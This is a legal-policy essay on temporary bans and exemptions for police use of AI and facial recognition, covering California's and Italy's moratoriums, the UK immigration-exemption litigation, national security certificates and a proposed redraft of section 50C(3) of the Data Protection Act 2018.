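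### When the safeguard expires

An end date has the opposite effect when it applies to a protection. In 2019 California passed AB 1215, which banned the police from using facial recognition with body cameras for three years from 1 January 2020. While campaigning for the ban, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of the state's 120 legislators through commercial software, which wrongly matched 26 of them to police mugshots.

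A bill to make California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022. The ban ended on 1 January 2023, and the state again had no statewide rule specific to the technology's use on body cameras. Because the ban expired automatically, police departments and their allies only had to block the bill, which is far easier than passing one in a legislature with several stages at which a bill can die. Nobody had to persuade a majority that the technology was now accurate enough, or propose conditions for its use.

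In December 2021, Italy put a moratorium on facial recognition cameras in public places until Parliament passed a law regulating them, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. Parliament had not passed one by then, and extended the moratorium to the end of 2025. The moratorium bound town councils and private companies but exempted police work against crime, subject to a favourable opinion from the data protection authority. Its end date therefore does not by itself explain the police's use of live facial recognition, which McConvey reported in October 2026.

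The Italian design was better than the Californian one in one respect, because it specified what was supposed to replace the ban. Its weakness was the final date, which allowed the companies and councils that wanted the cameras to wait for the moratorium to expire. If the moratorium could have ended only when a law took effect, they would have had a reason to press for the law.

Supporters of temporary bans reply that the alternative is often no ban at all, because legislators who would not ban a technology permanently may agree to ban it for three years. A permanent ban could also outlast the reasons for it as software improves. If accuracy was the only objection in 2019, a ban that still applied to a far better system in 2030 would be hard to defend. To address this, a law could set a review date, requiring an independent report after three years and a debate on it, while the ban stayed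 in force until the legislature voted to change it. Sweden's law on live facial recognition permits the technology, so it needs an end date as well as its planned review.

### A delayed start is not an expiry

The EU's Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months rather than ending them. The delay includes the duties for police tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend. Until the duties apply, people assessed by such systems lack the Act's safeguards, just as Californians lack the safeguards that lapsed there.

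The important difference between the EU and California is what happens if lawmakers do nothing more. In the EU, the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027, and any further delay requires a new regulation passed by the Parliament and the Council. In California, the protection does not return unless a new law is passed.

The Commission had a fair reason for asking for more time, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and some member states had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company can hardly prove that its system is accurate enough without an agreed way to measure accuracy. The Commission first proposed that the rules start to apply once it decided the standards were ready, or on a final date at the latest. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which was safer because the Commission's version would have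 given the executive some control over when the safeguards began.

But a delay can still do lasting damage. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so each month of delay lets police forces put more systems into service under the old conditions. By December 2027, they may be able to argue that applying the rules would disrupt work that depends on those systems. The institutions have also shown that they can move the date quickly when industry and governments want it. A postponement clause could limit the damage by applying only to duties that depend on the missing standards. It would then not delay duties such as keeping a log or having a trained officer check a result, which police forces can do without a European standard.

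### Writing the end date

A law that grants a temporary permission should specify what happens after it expires. "The experiment ends on 31 December 2030" leaves open whether a police force may keep the footage, the alerts and a model trained on them, and whether a permit signed by a prefect in November remains valid in the new year. A complete clause would end every permit on the same date, require deletion of this material except for evidence in a current case, and restore the earlier rule automatically, as happened with detention in Britain. The Commission's power to change the AI Act's high-risk list also has an end date, but it renews automatically unless someone objects, so those who want to keep it do not face the same burden.

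Legislators need the evaluation early enough to use it when deciding on renewal, and six months before the end date is a reasonable minimum. Someone other than the police or the supplier should write it. The statute could also end the permission three months after a missed deadline. For AI, the evaluation should cover the version of the software that the police will use after renewal. Legislators would learn little from an evaluation of the 2024 model about a 2030 model that also predicts which people in a crowd are about to fight.

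The French committee's experience shows that a good report is still not enough. The law could list in advance the results that would justify renewal, such as at least half of the alerts for each kind of event being correct. Parliament could override its own test by passing another law, but ministers would then have to explain in public why a detector that failed should stay in use. The easiest course might be to drop the luggage alerts and keep the ones that worked.

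Renewal should also require its own bill. The 2026 security law covered misuse of nitrous oxide, dangerous motorbike riding and illegal raves as well as algorithmic cameras. A member who wanted tougher rules on raves and an end to the cameras had to accept both or neither in the final vote. The contents list of the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du vendredi 10 juillet 2026* (2026) gives article 19, the video clause, about five of almost 40 pages. France's constitutional rule on amendments stopped the extension in 2025 because the bill was about transport, but it could not stop the 2026 extension because a general security bill is related to nearly everything the police do.

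An ordinary statute cannot force a future parliament to use a separate bill, but it can leave out any power to extend the date by regulation, and a chamber can require a separate bill in its own rules of procedure. The police might then lose an effective tool because a crowded timetable delayed the bill. Britain's last renewal of the 28-day limit suggests that a statute could reduce this risk by allowing one extension of up to six months, by a vote of both Houses, while the evaluation or the bill is finished.

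## Providing for review by courts

Between renewals, or where a law has no end date, a court is usually the only body outside government that can set an exemption aside. The extent of that power depends on the grounds of review.

If a minister makes regulations exempting police camera systems from testing and human review, a court can ask whether the enabling power covers them. If the Act allows exemptions only for police forces and the minister has included a private security firm, that part is invalid. Under human rights law, the court can also ask whether the exemption is necessary and proportionate. For example, it can ask whether the police could have kept human review and still found their suspects. Some laws also let the court ask whether the text of the exemption contains enough protection against careless or abusive officials. A judge can answer that last question without seeing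 secret evidence or second-guessing an operation. The courts decided the main British litigation on exemptions of this kind, which concerned immigration files, on that question.

### One exemption, three versions

Data protection law lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, object to its use and sometimes have it erased. The Data Protection Act 2018 set aside these rights wherever applying them would be likely to prejudice "effective immigration control".

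The government's reasons, set out in the High Court's judgment in *The3Million v Home Secretary* (2023), were that someone who learns from their own file that officers plan to detain them may disappear, and that an applicant who reads a caseworker's notes can adjust their evidence to fit. The claimants were Open Rights Group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain. They accepted that the government could have an exemption, but argued that the legislation itself had to contain the safeguards.

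The claimants relied on Article 23 of the UK GDPR, which requires an exemption to address, where relevant, matters including its purposes, who may use it, safeguards against abuse, risks to people's rights and whether people will be told about it. The government argued that officials' general duties, such as those under the Human Rights Act, gave enough protection. The High Court ruled for the government in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 26 May 2021 because the exemption addressed none of the matters listed in Article 23.

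The court gave the government until 31 January 2022 to amend the law. The second version left much of the protection to a policy document, which the Home Secretary would write, publish and "have regard to". The Information Commissioner had warned the Home Office in November and December 2021 that the draft fell short. Liberal Democrat peers gave a similar warning, but both Houses approved the regulations.

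The High Court found this version unlawful in March 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in *The3Million v SSHD* (2023). The judges objected that ministers could rewrite or abolish the safeguards in a policy document without returning to Parliament. They also found that the government's only assessment of the risks to people was in an unpublished note, which Parliament had not seen when it voted. They accepted that the Home Office needed flexibility, but said suitably worded legislation could provide it.

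| Version | Who could use it | Safeguards in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Anyone processing data for immigration control | None beyond the "likely to prejudice" test | Unlawful, May 2021 |
| 2022 | The Secretary of State | Case-by-case decisions, a record with reasons, and notice unless it would do harm; the rest left to a policy document | Unlawful, March and December 2023 |
| 2024 | The Secretary of State | As in 2022, plus a separate decision for each right on each occasion, attention to vulnerability, and a substantial risk that outweighs the person's interests; no policy document | The regulator was satisfied |

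Keaney, the regulator's deputy commissioner, told the Home Office that the third version met the court's requirements (*The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024*). In 2021 the EU had left immigration data out of its decision that British law protects personal data adequately. The European Commission ended that exclusion in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), citing the new safeguards.

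A compliant version of the exemption came almost six years after the Act passed and nearly three years after the first defeat in court. The Home Office never had to stop using the exemption, because the courts suspended each ruling to allow time for new regulations.

Meanwhile, the Home Office relied on the immigration exemption in 59 per cent of access requests in the first year, and in 66 per cent during the first five months of the 2022 version. Open Rights Group's *Immigration Exemption judged unlawful, excessive, wrong by Court of Appeal* put the figure as high as 72 per cent in 2021. In the debate on the third version, recorded in Hansard's *Tuesday 5th March 2024* (2024), the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe said the exemption was used "not very often", then gave a figure of around 70 per cent for the year to October 2023.

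He explained that in the vast majority of those cases the Home Office had removed only a small amount of data. The percentages don't reflect this because they count requests, not how much of each file was withheld. But even a single hidden line may contain the caseworker's mistake that an applicant needs to correct. The government had also told the High Court that it was likely to need to withhold information only rarely, which is hard to reconcile with doing so in two requests in three.

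The litigation improved the exemption's wording, but it is less clear whether it changed what officials did. Sharpe told peers that the regulations made existing safeguards explicit and that he did not expect training to change much. He had no data on the people affected by the unlawful versions. The regulator can see the Home Office's records of each decision but the public cannot, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the stricter test has reduced the exemption's use.

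### How far this carries over to AI

The immigration exemption could stop people from finding out that a computer had made a significant decision about them. It could restrict their right of access, which covers whether such a decision was made and the logic used. If a program flagged a couple's marriage as a probable sham, the exemption could keep that from them, and they would have little chance of contesting it. The exemption never released the Home Office from testing software, and it left the separate right concerning automated decisions in place.

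The legal reasoning is harder to transfer. British judges cannot normally hold part of an Act unlawful, but they could here because Parliament, on leaving the EU, had ranked the UK GDPR above the Data Protection Act. Parliament ended that ranking at the end of 2023. *Clear evidence of falling data protection standards in the UK*, an analysis by the law firm Bates Wells, concluded that nobody could now bring the same challenge against the Act's other exemptions, such as the one for preventing crime and collecting tax. On that view, someone asking for their immigration file has better protection than a pensioner asking about pension payments.

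The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made the position less certain. It added section 183B to the Data Protection Act 2018 (*Part 7 Supplementary and final provision*, 2018). The section preserves the old ranking for earlier laws that authorise data processing, including by "removing restrictions" on it. A claimant could argue that the 2018 Act's exemptions fit that description. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) understood the 2025 changes to give certain exemptions priority over the UK GDPR, and called the implications "still uncertain and debated".

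A British AI statute would not be subject to a higher-ranking data law, but a drafter could achieve much the same result by listing the required safeguards in the enabling power. The clause might require regulations exempting a police force to name the uses covered, the duties lifted, the safeguards that replace them and how people will learn of the exemption. Regulations that omitted any of these would exceed the power, which is an ordinary ground for a court to quash them. A later Act could still remove the requirement, but ministers would have to ask Parliament for it openly.

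Human rights law offers a weaker form of the same protection. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software performed worse for women or ethnic minorities. But the judges did not require new legislation, and the force later resumed using the technology under revised policies. A police force can therefore meet the human rights test with a policy document, which was not enough in the immigration case.

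### National security and private firms

On 6 October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases about data held by telecoms companies. In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), Britain had ordered companies to give its intelligence agencies bulk records of calls and internet use. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), France had required companies to keep such records and allowed its intelligence services to run the algorithms that its parliament had approved in 2015.

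The court held that EU telecoms law covered the companies' processing of the data, even when the state had ordered it. It rejected several governments' argument that EU law did not apply because the treaties leave national security to the member states. National law governs alone, subject to human rights, only where the state intercepts communications directly and imposes no duties on companies.

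The court held that EU law prohibited general, indiscriminate transfers like Britain's. It allowed France to require general retention or automated analysis, but only while the country faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body had to be able to review the decision. The criteria for automated analysis had to be specific and reliable, and a human had to re-examine any match before the authorities acted against the person. The court derived this duty of human review from fundamental rights, almost four years before the AI Act became law.

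Critics of the AI Act's national security exclusion say it departs from these rulings because it exempts companies that the court had kept under EU law.

The reply is that the court was interpreting the scope of a telecoms directive. A legislature may decide what its own statute covers, and nothing obliged the EU to regulate intelligence software in the AI Act. The judgment in *La Quadrature du Net* partly supports this reply. The court contrasted the telecoms directive with the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which excluded security work more broadly, regardless of who carried it out. The AI Act's wording is similar to that of the 1995 directive.

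The reply seems right about the Act's own duties. A claimant is unlikely to persuade a court to apply them to a firm whose system serves only an intelligence agency. But the exclusion does not cancel duties under other EU laws. A telecoms company that has to analyse its customers' data for the state is still bound by the 2020 rulings, so a court could require a person to re-examine a match. The court would find it harder to impose the AI Act's detailed requirements for accuracy testing, logging or technical documentation, because the Act does not apply.

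### Appeals against certificates

Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a tribunal can quash a British national security certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it does not simply replace the minister's view of what national security requires with its own.

The leading case is *Norman Baker MP v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, which the Information Tribunal decided under an earlier Act with much the same test. Baker asked MI5 for its data about him after a letter, apparently from a serving officer, suggested that the service had a file on him. MI5 refused, relying on a certificate. On 1 October 2001 the tribunal quashed the certificate because it gave a blanket exemption, under which MI5 did not have to consider whether answering a particular request would harm national security.

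The Home Secretary, David Blunkett, signed a replacement certificate ten weeks later. Hansard's *HC Deb 19 December 2001 vol 377 cc491-2W* (2001) records him saying that it took account of the tribunal's comments. As a result of Baker's appeal, MI5 gave him some data in April 2002, but it used the new certificate to refuse to confirm or deny that it held any more.

The tribunal quashed another certificate in July 2005, this time on an appeal by the Information Commissioner. The minister challenged that decision in the High Court in *Secretary of State for Home Department v The Information Tribunal*.

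Two men who sought records of their internment in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s waited much longer. They appealed against certificates in cases registered in 2014 and 2015. The Upper Tribunal's *Fryers and Hogg v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2019) records that, after the hearing had begun, the minister used provisions of the 2018 Act to withdraw the certificates, and issued new ones. The men appealed against the replacements, and the tribunal decided those appeals in January 2024, in *Fryers and Hogg v Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (2024). The minister may have had a good reason to reissue the certificates, since the law had changed, but a government can make a claimant start again if it can replace a certificate during a hearing.

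None of these cases concerned AI. The ruling against blanket exemptions suits requests from individuals, which an official can consider one at a time, but no official could review each of the millions of records that a model searches. For AI, the equivalent would be a separate justification for each system.

### Secrecy, standing and delay

A right of appeal is of little use to people who do not know that an exemption affects them. The immigration claimants avoided this problem by challenging the wording of the law, so they did not need to prove how officials had used it. English courts often allow campaign groups to bring such claims.

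American federal courts are stricter about standing, the right to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to section 702, the foreign surveillance power, by five votes to four. The claimants were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups with contacts abroad. They could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications, and the government kept its targets secret.

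Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, is a partial answer. People can complain to it on suspicion alone, and it can examine secret evidence. But someone who loses may learn only that the tribunal made no finding in their favour, not whether anyone was watching them. A statute could also give the regulator an express right to challenge any exemption, including a secret one. The Commissioner's successful appeal in 2005 shows the value of this, because a regulator can know about an exemption when the people affected do not.

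A successful challenge can still take years. Privacy International began its case in 2015, and by the time the EU's court ruled, Britain had left the EU. An AI system may go through several versions in that time, so a court may rule on a tool the agency has already replaced.

Governments also tend to change as little as they can after losing in court. The 2022 immigration regulations are the clearest example. In France, the highest administrative court accepted in 2021 that the terrorist threat justified general retention of communications data, provided that the government reviewed the threat regularly. The government then renewed the retention order by decree in the following years. The renewals complied with the EU ruling, which permits renewal while the threat lasts, but left the practice largely unchanged.

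It can be reasonable to give governments time to repair an exemption. If the first immigration ruling had taken effect at once, the Home Office might have had to disclose files in live investigations. The Court of Appeal said it could suspend a ruling only exceptionally, and for no longer than strictly necessary. In 2023 the government asked for around six months and was given three months.

A statute could make such delays less harmful by requiring temporary safeguards while a ruling is suspended, such as an independent official who approves each use of the exemption. It could refuse a second suspension if the replacement failed for the same reason as the original. It could also require the agency to reconsider decisions it had made under the unlawful version, starting with those where the exemption had hidden an automated decision from the person affected. The Home Office had used the exemption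 in most access requests for almost six years, so this requirement would have been expensive for it and given it a reason to get the second version right.

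## Worked example: redrafting a police exemption for more capable systems

It is better to get an exemption's wording right before a bill passes, because litigation over a badly drafted one can take years. Section 50C(3) of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 is a useful clause to practise redrafting. It lets police skip the safeguards on an automated decision if a human looks at the decision afterwards. The clause is less than a year old, and the government is preparing a Police Reform Bill that could amend it.

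### What the clause permits

The clause, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted, lifts all four of the usual safeguards, from telling the person to letting them contest the result, if three conditions hold. An exemption must be "required" for a listed reason, the force must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", and a human must be meaningfully involved in the reconsideration. Section 50C(4) lists five reasons:

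- not obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure;
- not harming the prevention, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the carrying out of sentences;
- public security;
- national security;
- the rights and freedoms of other people.

Suppose software working on a trafficking investigation finds that a suspect has booked a ferry and puts a marker on his car so that officers will stop it at the port. If placing the marker counts as a significant decision, the force can keep the decision from him, provided an officer reconsiders it soon afterwards.

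The word "required" sets a real test, since mere convenience would not meet it. But the clause lifts all four duties together, even where only telling the person would do harm, and nothing restores them once the suspect is in custody. By contrast, section 44 of the same Act, on the general information police must give people about their data, allows a restriction only "to the extent that and for so long as" it is necessary and proportionate. If the officer disagrees with the software, a sensible force would remove the marker, but section 50C(3) does not require it to do so or to tell the driver.

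The exemption is open to the police and to any other body that processes data under the Act's law enforcement rules, including government departments and councils that prosecute offences.

Section 50B forbids fully automated significant decisions based on sensitive data, such as the measurements used to match a face, unless the person consents or a law requires or authorises the decision. The exemption does not lift that ban. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises forces "specific powers" to use biometric technologies, so a new law might authorise such decisions as well as the use of cameras. If it does, section 50C(3) will start to matter for face matching.

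### The case for it

The previous rule was awkward for investigators. Under section 50 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* as first passed, a force had to notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable, and the person then had a month to ask for a human to reconsider. The section had no exception of its own for suspects, so a force that automated the ferry decision might have had to write to the trafficker. This may be one reason such decisions were scarce. *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance on the old rule from the data protection regulator (the ICO), describes solely automated decisions with an adverse outcome as "rarely used" in law enforcement.

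The new clause also improves on the old rule in one respect, by requiring a human to reconsider every exempt decision, whether or not anyone asks. A right to request a review mainly helps people who understand the letter and can argue their case.

Police leaders add that criminals use new technology too. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". A clause that lets software act immediately and an officer check later fits that argument well, provided someone has time to do the check.

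### Ten and a hundred times the volume

There appear to be no published figures on how many fully automated decisions British police make, so this example uses live facial recognition as a proxy. It is not fully automated today, because trained officers review every alert before acting, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The calculation is based on a hypothetical system in which each alert itself orders patrols to stop the person and an officer reconsiders the order afterwards.

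The starting figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Between September 2024 and September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces, with ten false alerts and 962 arrests. The statement doesn't give the total number of alerts, but South East Londoner, a local news site, reports that 0.56 per cent of alerts were false in 2025, which would imply a total of about 1,800. The table rounds this up to 2,000.

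It also assumes that a careful review takes 30 minutes and that a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. The only roughly comparable published time is for conversations in the street, where officers spoke to six of the ten people wrongly flagged, each for under five minutes. But under the ICO's guidance, a reviewer should consider all the input and output data, which takes longer than looking at two photographs.

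| | Published year | Ten times (projected) | A hundred times (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3 million (published) | 30 million | 300 million |
| Alerts, treated as decisions | 2,000 (assumed) | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| False alerts | 10 (published) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Review time at 5 minutes each (assumed) | 167 hours | 1,667 hours | 16,667 hours |
| Review time at 30 minutes each (assumed) | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
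| Full-time reviewers needed at 30 minutes | Fewer than 1 | 6 | 63 |
| Time per alert if the force keeps one reviewer | 48 minutes | 5 minutes | 29 seconds |

Even a hundredfold increase would not make human review of face matches impossible, because a force with more than 30,000 officers could find 63 reviewers. But section 50C(3) does not require the force to hire them. A force with one reviewer could let the time per alert fall to 29 seconds, or let a backlog build up and argue that nothing faster was "reasonably practicable".

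The tenfold column may soon be realistic. The government has paid £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces may also soon stop needing vans. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that police in Croydon, south London, made more than 170 arrests in six months using fixed cameras.

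Assuming a constant error rate is probably too pessimistic. South East Londoner reports that 87.5 per cent of alerts in 2020 were false, so accuracy has improved greatly since then. But the rate per face also depends on the watch list, because the software compares each passer-by with everyone on it. A list twice as long would produce roughly twice as many false alerts from the same crowd.

Scanning more faces does not necessarily bring more benefits. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, which produced one false match and no arrests. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many scans would have led to about 160 arrests. One false match is too few to estimate an error rate, but it is about the number expected from the Metropolitan Police's figures. If police expand scanning into places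 with fewer wanted people, false alerts will probably rise with the number of faces scanned, but arrests may not.

The calculation changes far more if the software starts making a different kind of decision. Face matching picks out about one passer-by in 1,500. Suppose a more capable system also judged behaviour and ordered a stop for one person in 100. Scanning today's three million faces would then produce 30,000 decisions, enough work for about nine reviewers. Scanning a hundred times as many would produce three million decisions, enough work for about 940 reviewers. No force is likely to hire that many, so a minister would be under pressure to use the power to define "meaningful" human involvement instead.

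Reviewers may miss mistakes even when there are enough of them. On these figures one alert in 200 is false, so someone who approved everything would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. The Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, who showed officers several identity documents. According to South East Londoner, they still held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him.

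### New tasks for the same software

Section 50C(3) applies to "a significant decision" and doesn't specify the kind of decision or software. This breadth mattered less when police forces bought separate programs to match faces and score risk, because each new use needed a budget and a contract, and someone had to consider it.

General-purpose models remove that pause. A force might license one in January to summarise crime reports. In March a sergeant adds an instruction to rank the suspects by urgency, and in June another instruction lets the model put markers on the cars of the top ten. The force can rely on the exemption for the June decisions from the first day, without buying a new system or any change in the law. It should still assess the impact of high-risk processing, but it does so itself, and the exemption does not depend on the assessment.

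AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, cause a further difficulty because the Act does not settle which steps count as separate "decisions". An agent assigned to a case might search three databases, drop one suspect, pick another and put a marker on his car, all within a few minutes. If an officer reconsiders the marker the next morning, whether the officer must also reconsider the choice of suspect depends on whether that choice was a separate decision.

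The officer may also use software to help with the reconsideration. Section 50C(5) requires the force to consider how far the conclusion on reconsideration itself rests on profiling, which covers an officer who uses a second model to check the first. But the subsection does not prohibit the officer from doing so.

The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat a change of task more strictly. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), an organisation that configures a general-purpose model for a listed high-risk use may give it a new intended purpose, and so take on all the duties of a provider. Under the draft, an agentic system is also assessed as a whole, so it is not exempt just because its individual steps are harmless. A British drafter could borrow the first idea and require a fresh decision when a system is given a new task, rather than when a new system is bought.

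JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the coming framework to be technology-neutral and to regulate tools by their purpose and function. That is right for safeguards, because broad wording covers tools that don't exist yet. But in an exemption, broad wording frees those tools from the safeguards before anyone has seen them work, so exemptions need to be narrow and technology-specific.

### A wider reading in official guidance

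Officials can also widen an exception when they interpret it. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but it exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. An AI agent posing as a buyer on a drugs market would be useless if it had to disclose that it was an AI.

In draft guidelines published in May 2026, the European Commission (2026) interpreted this exception broadly. It said the exception could cover other public authorities "or even private actors, such as security companies or financial institutions", if the law authorised them to use the system for one of those purposes. Under that interpretation, a bank with the right legal authority could have used software to question a customer about a suspected fraud without telling the customer they were dealing with software.

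The European Commission (2026) published the final version of the guidelines on 20 July. It no longer extends the exception to private actors, but still extends it to public authorities outside law enforcement. Because the guidelines do not expressly exclude private firms and do not bind a court, a bank could still argue that the Act's exception depends on what the law authorises, not on who operates the system.

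A less noticed change had the opposite effect and widened the exemption. The draft required the authorising law to "clearly specify the AI system". Under the final text, this is unnecessary where the authorised activity generally envisages such use. An old statute that lets detectives work undercover online might therefore authorise an AI agent that its drafters never imagined, as long as it states the purposes and circumstances and contains suitable safeguards. The Commission did add a useful limit for systems with several uses by making the exception depend on each deployment, so a chatbot that is exempt in undercover work must still identify itself when it answers routine questions from the public.

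None of this would show up in a comparison of the May and July texts of Article 50(1) alone. Something similar could happen in Britain, where the Home Office plans a statutory code of practice for police. A code that took a broad view of when an exemption is "required" would widen section 50C(3) without changing its wording.

### The clause rewritten

The redraft below is in plain English, and its numbers are suggestions.

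1. Only a territorial police force, the British Transport Police or the National Crime Agency may use this exemption.
2. A force may withhold a safeguard only if applying it would probably help a suspect in an identified investigation to escape or destroy evidence, put someone in physical danger, or expose a covert source. It must apply the safeguard once that risk has passed.
3. The exemption covers 5,000 decisions a year for each task that a force gives to a system. To go further, the force needs approval from an independent regulator, based on tests of the version in use.
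4. Within 24 hours, an officer must examine the evidence behind the decision, without relying on the system's own summary, and confirm or cancel it.
5. Every year, each force must publish how many decisions it exempted for each task, how many its officers cancelled and how long they took.
6. The exemption ends after three years unless Parliament passes an Act to renew it.
7. A decision that no officer confirms in time lapses. The force must undo its effects and tell the person once any risk in line 2 has passed.

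A force that cannot meet these terms can have an officer make the decision from the start, so that section 50C does not apply. The redraft therefore mainly takes up officers' time and does not stop the police from pursuing any suspect.

**Named bodies.** Parliament should start with a short list, because it is easier to add a body that has made its case than to remove one that has built its work around the exemption. This has drawbacks. Line 1 leaves out tax investigators, who need secrecy as much as detectives do when they pursue a large fraud, and a joint team would have to let the police control the data. Names also go out of date quickly, especially as the government is reorganising the police.

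**Purposes.** Line 2 drops "public security" and "the rights and freedoms of others", which could cover almost anything the police do. It also drops national security, which should matter little because the Act has a separate exemption for it. The change would affect preventive work more. An analyst looking for signs of a gang that nobody has identified yet has no "identified investigation" to cite, and would have to involve an officer in each decision. Police could fairly say that software helps most in this kind of work, but this is also where it is most likely to pick out people who have done nothing, so the extra work seems justified.

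**The cap.** On the assumed figures, a force would reach the cap of 5,000 decisions at two and a half times its present volume. Any cap is arbitrary, and a force might reach it during a riot, when it can least spare people to write an application. The clause could let a force exceed the cap for two weeks in an emergency. A force might also divide one task into three to get three allowances, so the regulator should decide what counts as a task.

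Gikay (2026) argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* for an Act that sets general rules and key safeguards, with detailed rules in secondary legislation that ministers can update. That would suit the cap, provided ministers could lower it by ordinary regulations but needed a stronger procedure to raise it. The obvious body to give approval is the watchdog that the Home Office plans to create, which could seek an injunction against a force. However, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner complains in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the plan does not yet say who will judge individual technologies or whether the watchdog will have enough resources. Resources matter because a regulator with too few staff would either approve everything or delay everything.

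The EU AI Act gives police 24 hours to seek authorisation after an urgent live search. At 200,000 decisions a year, this limit would require about 34 reviewers on duty every day. It would prevent a backlog, but it could also encourage officers to approve the last 50 cases of a shift unread. Line 4 therefore requires them to examine the evidence. The minister's power to define human involvement must not apply to this line, or regulations could allow a glance at a screen to count as examination.

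The count is the easiest addition, since the Metropolitan Police already publishes similar figures for live facial recognition. If a small number might reveal an operation, the force could give a range instead. A more serious problem is that a low cancellation rate can mean either accurate software or inattentive officers. Airports test their screeners' attention by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray queue. Police could similarly insert known false matches and publish how many the reviewers caught.

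Counts from every force would also help show whether false alerts fall disproportionately on black people, which one force cannot establish alone. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. A sample of 100 false alerts would make it much easier to tell whether such an imbalance was due to chance.

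**The end date** may make a force hesitate to buy a system that it might have to stop using in three years, and suppliers may charge more for a short contract. Experience with other police powers suggests that Parliament would probably renew the exemption whatever the evidence. Still, the date would oblige ministers to defend the exemption in light of the counts from line 5. Cases already under way need a transitional rule, so that police do not have to notify a suspect just because the exemption has expired.

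Police would fight the default in line 7 hardest. If two reviewers are ill and the deadline passes, the marker on the trafficker's car disappears and he boards the ferry. The exemption could let a senior officer extend the deadline once, by a day, where someone's life or safety is at risk. Without some default, though, a force that never reviews a decision keeps the benefit of it, and the person affected has no way of knowing that anything went wrong.

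A deeper objection to the default is that reviewers may also cancel correct alerts. If they caught eight of the ten false alerts in a year but wrongly cancelled 2 per cent of the correct ones, they would spare eight innocent people a stop and lose about 40 correct matches, including some suspects in serious crimes. Not all 40 people would be dangerous. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group, points out that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. But the trade-off is still uncomfortable, and it would get worse if the software improved and the reviewers did not.

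The redraft can reduce this problem by letting an unsure reviewer ask for more evidence within the 24 hours instead of cancelling. If the inserted test cases showed that officers were still cancelling many more correct decisions than false ones, Parliament would have good reason to replace their review with a better check when the exemption came up for renewal, while keeping the duty to tell people afterwards.
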